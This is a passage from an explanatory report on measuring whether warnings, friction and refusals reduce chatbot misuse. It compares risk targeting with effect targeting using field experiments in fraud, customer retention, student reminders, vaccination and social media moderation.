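A more direct remedy is a small holdout group. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains how the payments company Stripe uses one for suspected fraud. In the example, the fraud model would block 100,000 payments, but Stripe lets a random 5,000 of them through and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 that the model would block, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. Stripe can put a dollar figure on the fraud it lets through, which is much harder to do for a chatbot request that might help someone make a toxin.

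### When a successful safeguard makes the score look worse

When the operator in the example first restricted the exploit group, its original score correctly put that group at 20% and the general group at 5%. A year later, the observed rates were 2% and 5%. Anyone checking the score against these figures would conclude that it ranked the groups in the wrong order, although using it had prevented 1,800 accounts from causing harm.

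Manapat describes a similar puzzle in fraud detection. A model retrained after a year of blocking payments looked much worse than its predecessor. He attributes most of the drop to the blocked payments, whose outcomes were missing from the new data, though fraudsters might also have adapted.

A score can also look accurate while its use does harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get the treatment because their expected survival is shortest, even though their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, and the model still distinguishes patients who live longer from those who die earlier at least as well as before. An operator would make the same mistake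 if it stopped warning its highest scorers because it thought warnings wouldn't change their behaviour, when the warnings had been stopping some of them. Harm among high scorers would then rise, which would make the score look more accurate.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues study what a change in AUC, a measure of how well a score ranks cases, means in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy that treated either everyone or no one. If nobody was treated before and the highest-risk group now is, a fall in AUC means that the treatment helped, and a rise means that it did harm. They also show that if predicted rates match observed rates both before and after launch, using the score did not change outcomes, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where it had no effect.

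### Flags, requests, help and harm

So far, the outcome Y has meant that a user causes harm. An operator rarely sees this happen, so even with a holdout group, it has to choose which easier-to-observe events to count instead.

| Outcome | What it can stand for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged message: the classifier's output passes a threshold | Reviewers' workload, and violations if the classifier's error rates stay constant | Violations that the classifier doesn't flag |
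| Violating request: the user asks for something the rules forbid | An attempt to get forbidden help | Whether the model helped, and what the user intended |
| Useful help given: the answer would advance a harmful project | The chatbot's possible contribution to harm | Whether the user acted on it |
| Harm in the world: a victim suffers an injury or loss | What the operator wants to prevent | Harm that nobody reports or traces to the account |

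The best outcome to measure depends on the intervention. A refusal is meant to reduce the useful help a user gets, so measuring that help mainly tests whether the refusal works as designed. A warning may leave the model's answers unchanged. If it does, a fall in violating requests is better evidence that users are behaving differently.

Useful help from a chatbot adds to harm only if the user would otherwise have gone without it. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin points out more generally that a chatbot's measured effect depends on what it replaces. In one experiment he discusses, talking to GPT-3 for 15 minutes reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger online, while watching YouTube did not reduce it. Similarly, exploit code that anyone can download probably adds less to an attack than code the user couldn't have found or written.

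Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the oracle test, which they credit to Chouldechova and colleagues. The designer imagines a model that predicts the chosen label perfectly and asks what problems would remain. An operator with a perfect forecast of next month's flags still wouldn't know whether the chatbot had helped any of the flagged users, which of them were security professionals, or whether anyone had come to harm.

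### Why the classifier is a poor yardstick

A warning can change how people write without changing what they are trying to do, so a drop in flags may not mean less misuse. Operators may still judge warnings by flag counts because flags are plentiful and easy to collect.

Suppose 10% of users make violating requests in both the holdout group and the warned group. The classifier flags 80% of these users in the holdout group. In the warned group, they make the same requests in different words, and the classifier flags only 50% of these users. Ignoring false alarms, it flags 8% of the holdout group and 5% of the warned group. These rates are the same as in Lena's case, where the warning reduced harm by 3 percentage points, even though here the warning prevented no harm.

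Let v₀ and v₁ be the shares of users who make violating requests without and with a warning, and let s₀ and s₁ be the shares of those users whom the classifier flags. The fall in flags is

s₀v₀ − s₁v₁ = s₀(v₀ − v₁) + (s₀ − s₁)v₁

The term s₀(v₀ − v₁) reflects a real fall in violations, while (s₀ − s₁)v₁ reflects a fall in detection. Random assignment can't separate them, because the warning causes both. If detection stays the same, the second term is zero and flags fall by the same percentage as violations, so flags can still measure the relative change in violations.

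This can happen even when users aren't trying to avoid detection. A professional tester might respond to a warning by explaining the job more fully, which lowers the score and removes a false alarm. This is useful, but it doesn't reduce harm. The error can also go the other way. If the operator monitors warned accounts more closely, it will find more violations among them, just as heavier policing can produce more arrests without any more crime.

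Comparing the same users before and after a warning introduces another error, because the operator warned them when their scores were unusually high, and many of those scores would have fallen anyway.

### Measuring the outcome independently

The operator can ask people to grade conversations from both groups without telling them which group each came from or what score it received. The operator should remove the warning and any reply to it. In a test of refusals, it can show graders only the user's requests, although they may sometimes guess the group from what the user writes next.

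The graders also need to see conversations that the classifier did not flag. In the example above, a random audit of 500 users from each group would find about 50 violators in each, showing that only detection had changed. If only one user in a thousand were a violator, the same audit would often find none. In that case, the operator can sample high scorers more heavily and weight the results as Stripe does, so that a user with a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 users. But the estimate then depends heavily on a few low scorers with large weights, and violators who have changed their wording may be among them.

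A second classifier can cover every conversation at little cost. The operator should train it on different examples and not use it to choose or restrict users. Guerdan and colleagues suggest checking a model against several imperfect measures of the same thing, and a fall in measured misuse is better evidence if it appears in both classifiers. But the same change in wording could cause both to miss misuse, so the operator still needs people to grade conversations from each group to check how much the second classifier misses.

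Reports from outsiders don't depend on the classifier. Stripe learns about fraud when cardholders dispute payments, which can take weeks or months, so it waits about 60 days before using recent data. For chatbots, the equivalents are complaints from victims and reports from security companies or the police. Few of these are likely to identify an account, and an experiment might need very many users to detect a difference. The operator's later bans are easier to count, but if the same classifier triggers them, they share its errors. The operator may also miss displacement, since harm done through another service may never appear in its records.

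When harm is too rare or too slow to measure, researchers can use a surrogate outcome, an earlier event that stands in for it. Let S be whether a user makes a violating request, and W = 1 if the user gets a warning. To use S to estimate the effect on harm, the operator typically needs to assume that

E[Y given S, X, W = 1] = E[Y given S, X, W = 0]

This means that among users with the same features and the same surrogate outcome, the rate of harm is the same with or without a warning.

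The assumption fails if the warning mainly deters users who would not have caused harm. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 users in the holdout group make violating requests. Ninety are curious and 10 are serious, and five of the serious users go on to cause harm. In a warned group of 1,000, the warning stops 50 of the curious users and none of the serious ones. Violating requests fall by half, so the operator would expect harm to fall by half too, but five users still cause harm. For refusals, the amount of help the chatbot gives can also fail as a surrogate for harm if users find the help elsewhere.

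An operator can check the assumption only where it observes both the surrogate and the harm. Spam and payment scams are plausible places to start, because they are common and victims complain. A surrogate that works for scams might still fail for network intrusions or toxins, where the mix of curious and serious users could be quite different.

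## Field experiments that compared risk targeting with effect targeting

Once an operator has chosen an outcome to measure, it can test whether its riskiest users are the right ones to warn. Researchers have run similar tests on phone customers, students, patients and poor households.

Field experiments that compare risk targeting with effect targeting rarely need a separate campaign for each. Suppose an operator warns a random half of its users. About 500 of the 1,000 users with the highest misuse scores will have had a warning. If 60% of the unwarned users in this group cause harm and 58% of the warned users do, warnings reduce the share who cause harm by 2 percentage points. The operator can make the same calculation for the 1,000 users with the largest estimated harm reduction. Because the two groups are the same size, warning the one with the larger average reduction prevents more harm.

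The operator has to build each list without using the outcomes it will later use to judge that list. Otherwise, warned users who happened not to misuse the chatbot will end up near the top, and the list will look better than it would with new users.

### Customers about to leave

Many phone companies and subscription services send discounts or gifts to the customers most likely to leave. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) tested this practice with two randomized experiments. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some customers' renewal messages, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up their accounts. Ascarza used the results to predict how much an offer would lower each customer's chance of leaving. She then compared targeting the customers with the largest predicted drop to targeting those most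 likely to leave.

Effect targeting lowered the share of customers who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points compared with risk targeting, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave. Both types of campaign were simulated with data from the experiments, as Grewal (2019) notes in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, so the gain in a new campaign might differ.

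*In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2018) suggests that some high-risk customers may be so fed up with a company that no offer will keep them. The paper also says that as a customer gets closer to leaving, the risk rises but the chance of changing the customer's mind falls, so the best moment for an offer may come before the risk peaks. Chatbot accounts could follow the same pattern. By the time an account has collected enough flags for a very high score, its owner may already be committed to an attack.

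Retention efforts can also backfire. In *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016) studied 64,147 customers of a South American mobile phone company who would have saved money on a different plan. The company phoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, to recommend a better plan and offer $15 of extra credit a month for three months. Over the next three months, 10.0% of these customers left, compared with 6.4% of those the company did not call. The researchers found evidence that the call may have disturbed a habit of staying put and may have reminded customers how much they had been overspending.

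This matters for risk targeting because most people on a list of likely leavers would have stayed anyway. Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues cite a contest between prediction models in which about 2% of all customers left, compared with about 4% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. If a company contacted everyone in that tenth, about 96% of them would be customers who were going to stay.

Likely leavers can respond well, though. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* describes an experiment at a large telecommunications company, which put a random selection of likely leavers on a list to call. This cut the share who left by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2% to 15.3%. The experiment covered only likely leavers, so it can't show that they were the best people to call, but the same drop would have been hard to achieve among lower-risk customers. If customers had a 5% risk of leaving, the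 calls would have had to prevent 38% of their departures, compared with 11% among the likely leavers.

### Students who might miss a deadline

The City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural science non-profit, ran the financial aid trial that Athey and colleagues analysed. It took place in 2017 and 2018 and included over 53,000 community college students who had not yet renewed their applications for federal aid. The control group got only the college's usual emails. Other students got additional emails and texts, including one telling them that many people finish the form within half an hour and another that listed their status as not renewed.

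The 2017 trial included 25,167 students, half of whom got the reminders. The reminders raised the share who filed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%, a gain of 6.4 points. The gain was larger in 2018, at 12.1 points, but only about one student in seven went without reminders that year. Athey and colleagues therefore used the 2017 data to compare ways of choosing whom to remind.

The college wanted students to file, so risk here means the chance of missing the deadline. Risk targeting means reminding the students least likely to file. The table shows how much of the gain the college would have kept if it had reminded only half of the students instead of all of them.

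| Half that gets reminders | Share of the full gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Least likely to file | Less than a third | |
| Chosen at random | 50% | |
| Largest effect, according to a causal forest | 68% | 60–77% |
| Largest effect, according to a simple model | 75% | 67–84% |

Risk targeting did worse than choosing students at random. Reminding the students most likely to file worked well, and for large groups it beat the causal forest. The best order was to remind students with a middling likelihood of filing first and those least likely to file last.

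A causal forest consists of thousands of decision trees. Each tree divides students into groups by features such as age and grades, using the divisions that best separate those who respond strongly to reminders from those who respond weakly. To estimate the effect on one student, the method compares reminded and unreminded students who are often grouped with that student.

The simple model applies the constant shift in log-odds described earlier to a prediction of each student's chance of filing without reminders. It did somewhat better than the forest, although the confidence intervals overlap. Athey and colleagues attribute this to noise, since the differences between students were modest and the forest had to estimate them from limited data. In their simulations, the forest did better at every budget only when they made the effects vary three times as much as in the original estimates.

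The forest was better at ranking students by how much they would gain than at estimating the size of the gains. Athey and colleagues checked its estimates with a regression whose slope would be about 1 if the predicted differences were the right size and about 0 if they were noise. The slopes ranged from 0.55 to 0.79. With a slope of 0.76, a student whose predicted gain is 10 points larger than another's will on average gain 7.6 points more. An operator with similar estimates for warnings could use them to choose which users to warn, but it would have to shrink the predicted differences before forecasting how much harm that choice would prevent.

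Much of the difference in students' responses was explained by whether they were still enrolled. Students who had dropped out by the time the reminders began responded less, and dividing students by enrolment separated strong from weak responses about as well as dividing them into groups of the same size by the forest's estimates. One of the simple facts a chatbot operator knows about its users, such as whether they have verified their identity, might be similarly useful, but the operator would need an experiment to find out which.

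### Reminders and persuasion

A reminder may do little for people who don't intend to act. In *Scaling Nudges*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 123 trials of reminders, simpler forms and other light-touch interventions, with over 20 million participants. The effects tended to be smaller when few people in the control group did what the intervention encouraged. In two trials, Covid vaccination messages also had less effect on people who had skipped their recent flu shots. Saccardo and colleagues argue that these interventions mostly help people who already want to act but forget, put it off or run into a small obstacle.

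The comparison across trials doesn't prove that unmotivated people are less responsive, because a constant shift in log-odds would also produce smaller gains where few people would have acted anyway. Brody and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence from flu vaccination research in which they tested different messages on the same kinds of people.

In one of their experiments, which sent text messages to more than 14,000 patients with upcoming doctor's appointments, the right people to target depended on the message. UCLA Anderson Review's *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Nudges* reports that a simple reminder raised vaccination by 3.8 points among people who had been vaccinated the year before but had no effect on the others. A video that corrected misconceptions about the vaccine raised vaccination by 3.8 points among people who watched it and had not been vaccinated the year before, but made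 no significant difference to past vaccinators.

The researchers then worked with a pharmacy chain and nearly three million of its customers. The chain insisted on putting the video's information in a short text, and this version didn't help people who had skipped the previous year's vaccine. The reminder still helped past vaccinators, but by only about 1 point. A chatbot operator might get a similar result if it shortened a careful explanation of its rules to a one-line notice.

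The Covid trials also show that a measured effect can depend on where and when researchers count outcomes. Within four weeks, reminders raised vaccinations at the health system that sent them by 2.8 points. When Saccardo and colleagues counted vaccinations anywhere in California, the gain fell to 1.0 point, and after eight weeks it was 0.05 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Many people had only changed where they got vaccinated or done it sooner. A chatbot operator could be misled in the same way if warned users take their requests elsewhere. If the most determined users are also the most likely to leave, the operator will overestimate the effect of warnings most among users with the highest risk scores.

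### Five trials with less data

Most organisations have far fewer people to experiment on than a pharmacy chain. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2025) compared risk targeting with effect targeting on five randomized trials, four of which had fewer than 800 people in the analysis. They trained one model on the control group to predict each person's baseline risk and another to predict the effect of treatment. They then ranked people by each prediction and evaluated the two rankings on held-out data.

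| Intervention | Outcome | People analysed | Effect targeting compared with risk targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to very poor families in India | Household spending | 796 | No clear difference |
| Job training in the United States | Income | 722 | Appeared better, but within the margin of error |
| Licorice gargle before surgery | Throat pain | 236 | No clear difference |
| Acupuncture | Headache severity | 401 | No clear difference |
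| Smaller kindergarten classes in Tennessee | Test scores | 3,712 | Clearly better |

In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain. Estimated effects also varied widely among people with the same risk. In the job training trial, the average effect was about the same at every level of risk. Risk targeting tended to do better than choosing people at random, but the difference was not statistically clear in any of the five trials.

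Effect targeting clearly did better than risk targeting only in the class-size trial, which had more than four times as many people as any of the others. This fits Sharma and Wilder's explanation that most of the trials had too little data, or recorded too few useful features, to predict who would benefit.

Sharma and Wilder also report much larger gains for effect targeting in all five trials, but these come from a simulation. To imitate a very accurate model, they let the ranking use information about how each person's treatment had turned out. As they acknowledge, nobody has that information when deciding whom to treat. Using it also lets chance affect the ranking. If a warning had exactly the same effect on every user, some warned users would still have a month with little misuse by chance, and a ranking based partly on outcomes would place them near the top, as if they were the most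 responsive. The simulated gains are therefore better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

A policymaker might prefer risk targeting even if it does less good overall, because it gives more help to people who are worse off. Sharma and Wilder calculated how strong this preference would have to be to justify risk targeting, by comparing the weight a policymaker gives to someone at the 75th percentile of risk with the weight given to someone at the 25th. They repeated the calculation after selectively deleting various amounts of data, to imitate records of treatment that was not randomly assigned.

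With only the features available in practice and 5% of the class-size data deleted, risk targeting became the better choice once a higher-risk person counted about 12 times as much as a lower-risk person. With 40% deleted, a ratio of about 2 was enough. For the grants and the gargle, risk targeting did at least as well as effect targeting even when everyone counted equally. But in the simulation, no ratio up to 100 made risk targeting the better choice for the class-size trial.

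A chatbot operator has little reason to give users with high risk scores extra weight for their own sake, because warnings and bans mainly protect other people. It may still want to weight some harms more heavily than others, as companies do when losing one customer would cost them more than losing another. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* ranks customers by how much profit a retention offer adds after its cost. In two field experiments, this led to significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models did. An operator could likewise rank users by the expected reduction in damage, if it could quantify the damage.

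### Poverty and blood pressure

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how aid programmes often identify the poorest households by simple signs such as a thatched roof. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) studied a charity's cash transfers in Kenya and predicted both how poor each household was and how much it would gain. They concluded that choosing households by poverty alone was unattractive under standard measures of welfare, unless the people in charge had an extremely strong preference for helping the worst off.

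In the 2022 version of the paper, Haushofer and colleagues also showed that someone using simpler prediction models could reach a different conclusion. Two analysts at a chatbot company could therefore disagree about whom to warn based on the same experiment, and the company might need another trial to settle it.

Medical researchers have proposed a similar change in how doctors choose patients for intensive blood pressure treatment. *The High-benefit Approach* contrasts the usual rule of treating people with a systolic pressure of at least 130 with treating those whose cardiovascular risk is likely to fall most as a result. According to *Machine learning in hypertension*, Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) used a causal forest to look for these people in two large trials, SPRINT and ACCORD BP.

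Blood pressure is only one contributor to cardiovascular risk, so this work is weaker evidence about risk targeting than the student trial. An older smoker with a reading of 128 may be in more danger than a healthy young adult with a reading of 135, and a doctor who treats only the second isn't really targeting by risk. An operator that ranked accounts only by their number of flagged messages would have the same problem.

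SPRINT also shows how hard it is to find out who benefits most. Intensive treatment reduced cardiovascular risk by 25% overall, and the original analysis found no significant differences in its effect across demographic groups. A later analysis found that the effect among Black participants depended on whether they lived alone. That difference may be real, but researchers who check many combinations of features will find some differences by chance, so basing treatment on this one would be risky until another trial confirms it.

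### How misuse compares

Risk targeting failed most clearly in the student trial, where students had on average a 63% chance of missing the deadline. A constant shift in log-odds helps most when that chance is near 50%, and the students least likely to file were well above that. Most chatbot accounts presumably have a risk of misuse far below 50%, so the student result is weaker evidence against misuse scores than it first appears.

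The retention experiments are more worrying for an operator. Some offers made high-risk customers more likely to leave, which a helpful shift of the same size for everybody can't explain. Those customers must have reacted differently from the rest, and an operator can't rule out the same problem with warnings just because misuse is rare.

Interventions against misuse may backfire less often than attempts to keep customers. A customer annoyed by a call from a phone company can respond by leaving, which is what the company was trying to prevent. A chatbot user annoyed by an unfair warning is much more likely to cancel a subscription than to start breaking into networks. The operator has still treated that user badly, but it hasn't caused the harm it was trying to stop.

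A warning, like a reminder, works only if the person decides to act on it. In the two trials where risk targeting did at least as well as effect targeting even with equal weights, people got a grant or a treatment for pain, which could help them whatever their intentions. Refusals and restrictions are more like the grant and the treatment, since they limit what a user can get from the chatbot whether or not the user cares about the rules. A misuse score may therefore be more useful for choosing whom to restrict than whom to warn, as long as restricted users don't move to another service.

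Users with the highest misuse scores may also have stopped paying attention to warnings, since they have often received the most. In field experiments with nearly half a million customers, Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) found that people responded less after repeated contact and that their responsiveness recovered only slowly. Another warning might therefore do less for these users than a first warning would do for someone with a newer account. Ebbes and colleagues also attribute about two-thirds of the variation in customers' responses to differences that the recorded features did not capture. If chatbot users are similar, even a good model of who responds to warnings will miss much of the variation.

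The hardest problem is probably getting enough data. The reminders cut students' risk of missing the deadline by about a tenth, from 63% to 57%. Suppose a warning also cuts the risk of misuse by a tenth, but from 1% to 0.9%. To measure that average effect with the same relative precision, an operator would need roughly four million users, about 160 times as many as the 2017 student trial had, and even more to compare different kinds of user. The largest chatbot services might manage this for spam or scams. For rarer harms, a simple model built on the misuse score, like the one that worked best for the students, is probably more realistic than estimating the effect separately for each kind of user.

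## What warnings, friction and refusals do to user behaviour

The students and phone customers in those experiments were doing nothing wrong. Trials by social media companies and criminologists are closer to chatbot misuse, because they tested warnings and penalties on people who were about to break a rule or had just broken one. Most of these trials enrolled only people who had already shown some sign of the behaviour, so at best they can compare light offenders with heavy ones, but they can't compare either group with ordinary users.

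### A pause before posting

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes a prompt that Twitter tested in early 2021. When a user tried to send a reply that Twitter's classifier rated as offensive, the prompt showed the text again and let the user send, edit or delete it. Twitter randomly assigned 219,052 users, when they first wrote such a reply, either to see these prompts or never to see them. Over six weeks, the prompted users sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, an average of 5.80 instead of 6.20. The total number of replies did not change significantly.

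Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited the other 22%. The researchers compared 100 edited replies with the originals and judged 37% to be less offensive, 3% more offensive and the rest about the same. In 18% of the sample, the writer had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. Twitter counted offensive replies with the same classifier that triggered the prompt, so part of the 6.4% reduction may come from offensive replies that the classifier no longer detected.

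Heavy offenders responded to their first prompt about as often as light ones. Users who went on to receive five or more prompts cancelled 11% of their first prompted replies, as did users who received only one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some users in the light group may have become heavy offenders if the first prompt hadn't changed their behaviour.

Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer prompted users wrote a second offensive reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. These figures are cumulative, so the larger drop at the fifth reply doesn't necessarily mean that prompts had a stronger effect on heavy offenders. Among users who wrote a second offensive reply, 52.9% of the control group and 50.8% of the prompted group wrote a third, a relative difference of about 4%. Among those who wrote a fourth, the relative difference in how many wrote a fifth was less than 2%. Either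 the prompts were wearing off or the users still writing offensive replies by then were harder to influence. With each prompt they saw, users also became more likely to send a reply unchanged.

Katsaros and colleagues designed the prompt for people who post in anger and regret it later. Some chatbot misuse is probably similar, such as an angry request for help getting into a former partner's email, but a carefully planned intrusion is not.

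### Threats of suspension and arrest

A warning can also threaten a penalty. For *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues found 27 users whom Twitter had just suspended in 2020, and picked out 4,327 of their followers who used hateful terms in at least 3% of their tweets. They randomly divided these followers into a control group and six groups that each got a different warning. The researchers tweeted the warnings publicly from small accounts they had set up, telling users that Twitter had suspended someone they followed and that hateful language could get them suspended too.

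In the week after users were warned, the share of their tweets that were hateful fell by 0.7 percentage points from an average of about 7%, a drop of a tenth. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021), politely worded warnings reduced it by 15% to 20%, but the effect had faded a month later. Such a short-lived effect is easy to miss, because if a warning cuts misuse by 10% for a week and then does nothing, an operator that counts misuse over four weeks will see a drop of only about 2.5%.

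Yildirim and colleagues found no differences in the effect by users' number of followers, anonymity or activity on Twitter. None of these measures how hateful a user was, so the trial can't show whether the worst offenders responded less. None of the estimates, for any version of the warning, pointed to more hateful language afterwards, which is some reassurance about backfiring, although an average can hide some provoked users among a larger number of persuadable ones. The researchers caution that a warning from Twitter itself might provoke a different reaction.

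Researchers in Australia tested warnings on people seeking sexual material close to the legal limit. They built a real fitness website and placed fake advertisements on it for pornography with adult women who looked younger, as a legal stand-in for child sexual abuse material. They randomly sent visitors who clicked either straight to the fake pornography site's entrance page or to a full-screen warning first. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) reports the first trial, with 419 people. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) covers a second trial, which used a fake site for sharing sexual images of women. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) reports a return to the first kind of site with new messages.

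| Trial | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, pornography | 73% | 48–62% |
| 2022, image sharing | 60% | 38–43% |
| 2024, pornography | about 75% | 35–47% |

In the first trial, the most effective messages told visitors that the material might be illegal or that police could trace their IP addresses. In the 2024 trial, therapeutic messages also worked, but the deterrent message had a larger estimated effect.

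These effects are several times larger than Twitter's, but the researchers measured only a single click, moments after the warning. They could not see whether people who turned back looked for similar material elsewhere. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime prevention research, notes that the first two trials collected no information about participants beyond their IP addresses and included no subgroup analysis. Most participants were probably light offenders. The researchers had advertised the fitness site to young Australian men, who came across the fake advertisements there instead of searching for them.

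In a British project called reThink, the pornography site Pornhub began in 2021 to show a warning to anyone in the UK whose search terms suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material. In 2022 it added a simple chatbot that directed them to a confidential helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) counts 4.4 million warnings and reports that such searches became less common during the project. The chatbot appeared 2.8 million times, leading to 1,656 requests for more information and about 68 calls or online chats with the helpline.

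In most sessions that triggered a warning, the user did not make another search of the kind that triggered it. But every session got the warning, and the data don't cover the period before the warnings began, so nobody knows how many of these users would have stopped anyway. Scanlan's slides on the project, *reThink Chatbot*, also refer to users who didn't stop. These users matter most to an operator that wants to know whether warnings affect determined users, but the evaluation can't show whether the warnings made them search less.

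### Light and heavy offenders in Nigeria

The largest of the trials to separate more hateful users from less hateful ones took place on X (formerly Twitter). In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) enrolled 73,136 Nigerian users who had posted, shared or liked ethnic hate speech at least twice. For 20 weeks, the researchers paid X to show some of these users a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities encouraged better behaviour. Unlike a misuse warning, the video appealed to everyone in the treatment group without accusing or threatening anyone.

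Hate posts fell by 2.5% in the treatment group relative to the control group. X delivered the video to only 45.8% of the users in the treatment group, so if the video had no effect on the others, hate posts fell by about 5.5% among those who received it (2.5 / 0.458). About three quarters of the reduction lasted through the four months after the campaign, far longer than the effect of a single warning tweet, possibly because the campaign had repeated its message for months.

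The users' total posting also fell, though, by 4.6%. That was at least as much as the fall in their hate posts, so the videos may have led people to use X less in general rather than to post a smaller share of hateful content. Warnings that drove people away from a chatbot would likewise reduce legitimate use along with misuse.

Hate posts fell by 3.2% among users whose earlier posts contained a below-median share of hate, but there was no statistically significant effect among the more hateful half. This is the most direct sign in these trials that heavy offenders respond less, but it is not conclusive, because a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another don't prove that the groups differ.

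The results differ when the same users are divided by how much they posted. Hate posts fell by 4.3% among those who posted more than the median, with no significant effect among those who posted less. An operator could therefore reach opposite conclusions about its riskiest users depending on how it calculates the risk score. A score that adds up flagged messages will rank very active users near the top, and in Nigeria active users responded more. A score that averages risk over all of a user's messages will give high ranks to people who do little on the service except misuse it, and their closest equivalents in Nigeria showed no clear response.

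The campaign also affected people who never saw the videos. Jahani and colleagues looked at 400 accounts outside the trial whose posts the participants had often shared. For each additional percentage point of an account's audience that was in the treatment group, participants reposted its hate posts 2.9% less. Other users reposted them 2.1% less, although that estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers calculate that the average account lost about half of its hate reposts, and suspect that X's ranking system was showing the accounts' posts to fewer people.

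A social media company may be able to limit what the worst offenders achieve by influencing their audience, even if the offenders ignore every message. Chatbot operators have much less to gain from this approach because chatbot conversations are mostly private. The main exception may be online groups where people share ways to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

### Deleting comments above a threshold

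*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studies comments that Facebook deletes automatically, and compares first-time offenders with repeat offenders. Deletions were not randomly assigned, so the study relies on the fixed classifier score above which Facebook acts. Comments just above and just below this cut-off are almost the same, but Facebook is much more likely to delete those above it. If the two groups of commenters later behave differently, the deletions are the likely cause.

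Passing the cut-off doesn't guarantee deletion, because other systems can block it, and Facebook may delete a comment with a lower score after a user reports it. The researchers correct for this by dividing one jump by another:

effect of deletion = change in later rule-breaking at the cut-off / change in the probability of deletion at the cut-off

Suppose that passing the cut-off raises the probability of deletion from 30% to 80%, and that the users concerned go on to break 0.05 fewer rules each. The effect of a deletion is then 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1 fewer violations per user. (These numbers are invented.)

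The study examined a classifier for threats and incitement to violence and covered 412 million comments by American adults in the summer of 2022. First-time offenders got a warning when Facebook deleted their comment. Users with a recent violation also couldn't post for a day, and the researchers left that day out of the follow-up period. The table shows how many fewer of each user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted, with 95% confidence intervals.

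| Days of follow-up | First-time offenders | Repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.15) | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) |
| 14 | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.20) | 0.16 (0.03 to 0.28) |
| 21 | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.27) | 0.17 (−0.01 to 0.34) |
| 28 | 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29) | 0.28 (0.07 to 0.48) |

First-time offenders just below the cut-off had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted over the next week, and deletion prevented about half of that. Users whose comments were deleted also posted about 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, compared with an average of 13. By the fourth week the difference in how much they commented was no longer clear, but they were still breaking fewer rules.

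Repeat offenders improved by about as much as first-time offenders, although the estimates for them are less precise. They had also received a harsher penalty, so they might have responded less to a deletion and a warning alone. The method only measures effects close to the cut-off, so users whose comments score far above it could react quite differently.

Facebook also has a lower cut-off, above which it hides a comment from anyone who hasn't chosen to see all comments. Hiding had no clear effect on users' later behaviour, possibly because deletion came with a warning, while someone whose comment is hidden may not notice. If so, a chatbot operator that quietly sends risky requests to a weaker model might limit the help a user gets without discouraging the next attempt. But the lower cut-off also catches milder comments, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

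In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced later rule-breaking among users whose own comments Facebook had not deleted. The researchers found no clear effect in longer threads.

### Friction that spreads to other topics

Friction may work simply because it makes an action more trouble. Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, cite a browser security experiment in which 79% of participants heeded a warning that interrupted them, compared with 13% for one they could ignore. They found a similar pattern with warnings about disinformation websites. In a follow-up with 238 people, the size of the effect didn't seem to depend on whether people understood the warning or felt threatened by it, so the extra effort of continuing may have put them off.

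People in these experiments had little reason to continue past the warnings. A browser warning protects the person who reads it, and participants in the disinformation study could get the same fact from another website. A user who wants a chatbot to write an attack tool loses something by stopping, and an extra click takes little effort by comparison.

*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested friction directly on an AI system, but its subject was over-reliance, where people lean on AI when they would do as well without it. One hundred participants answered multiple-choice questions on four subjects and could press a button to see a language model's answer. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers added a second button in any subject where the participant had beaten the model on a short quiz, with text that asked whether they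 really wanted to see the answer and compared their accuracy with the model's.

Participants in the friction group asked for the model's answer less often, and their own accuracy did not change significantly. But they also asked less often in biology, where nobody had done well enough on the quiz to get the second button. They may have decided from the other subjects that the model was unreliable, since they rated it lower in every subject, or they may have become more confident in themselves.

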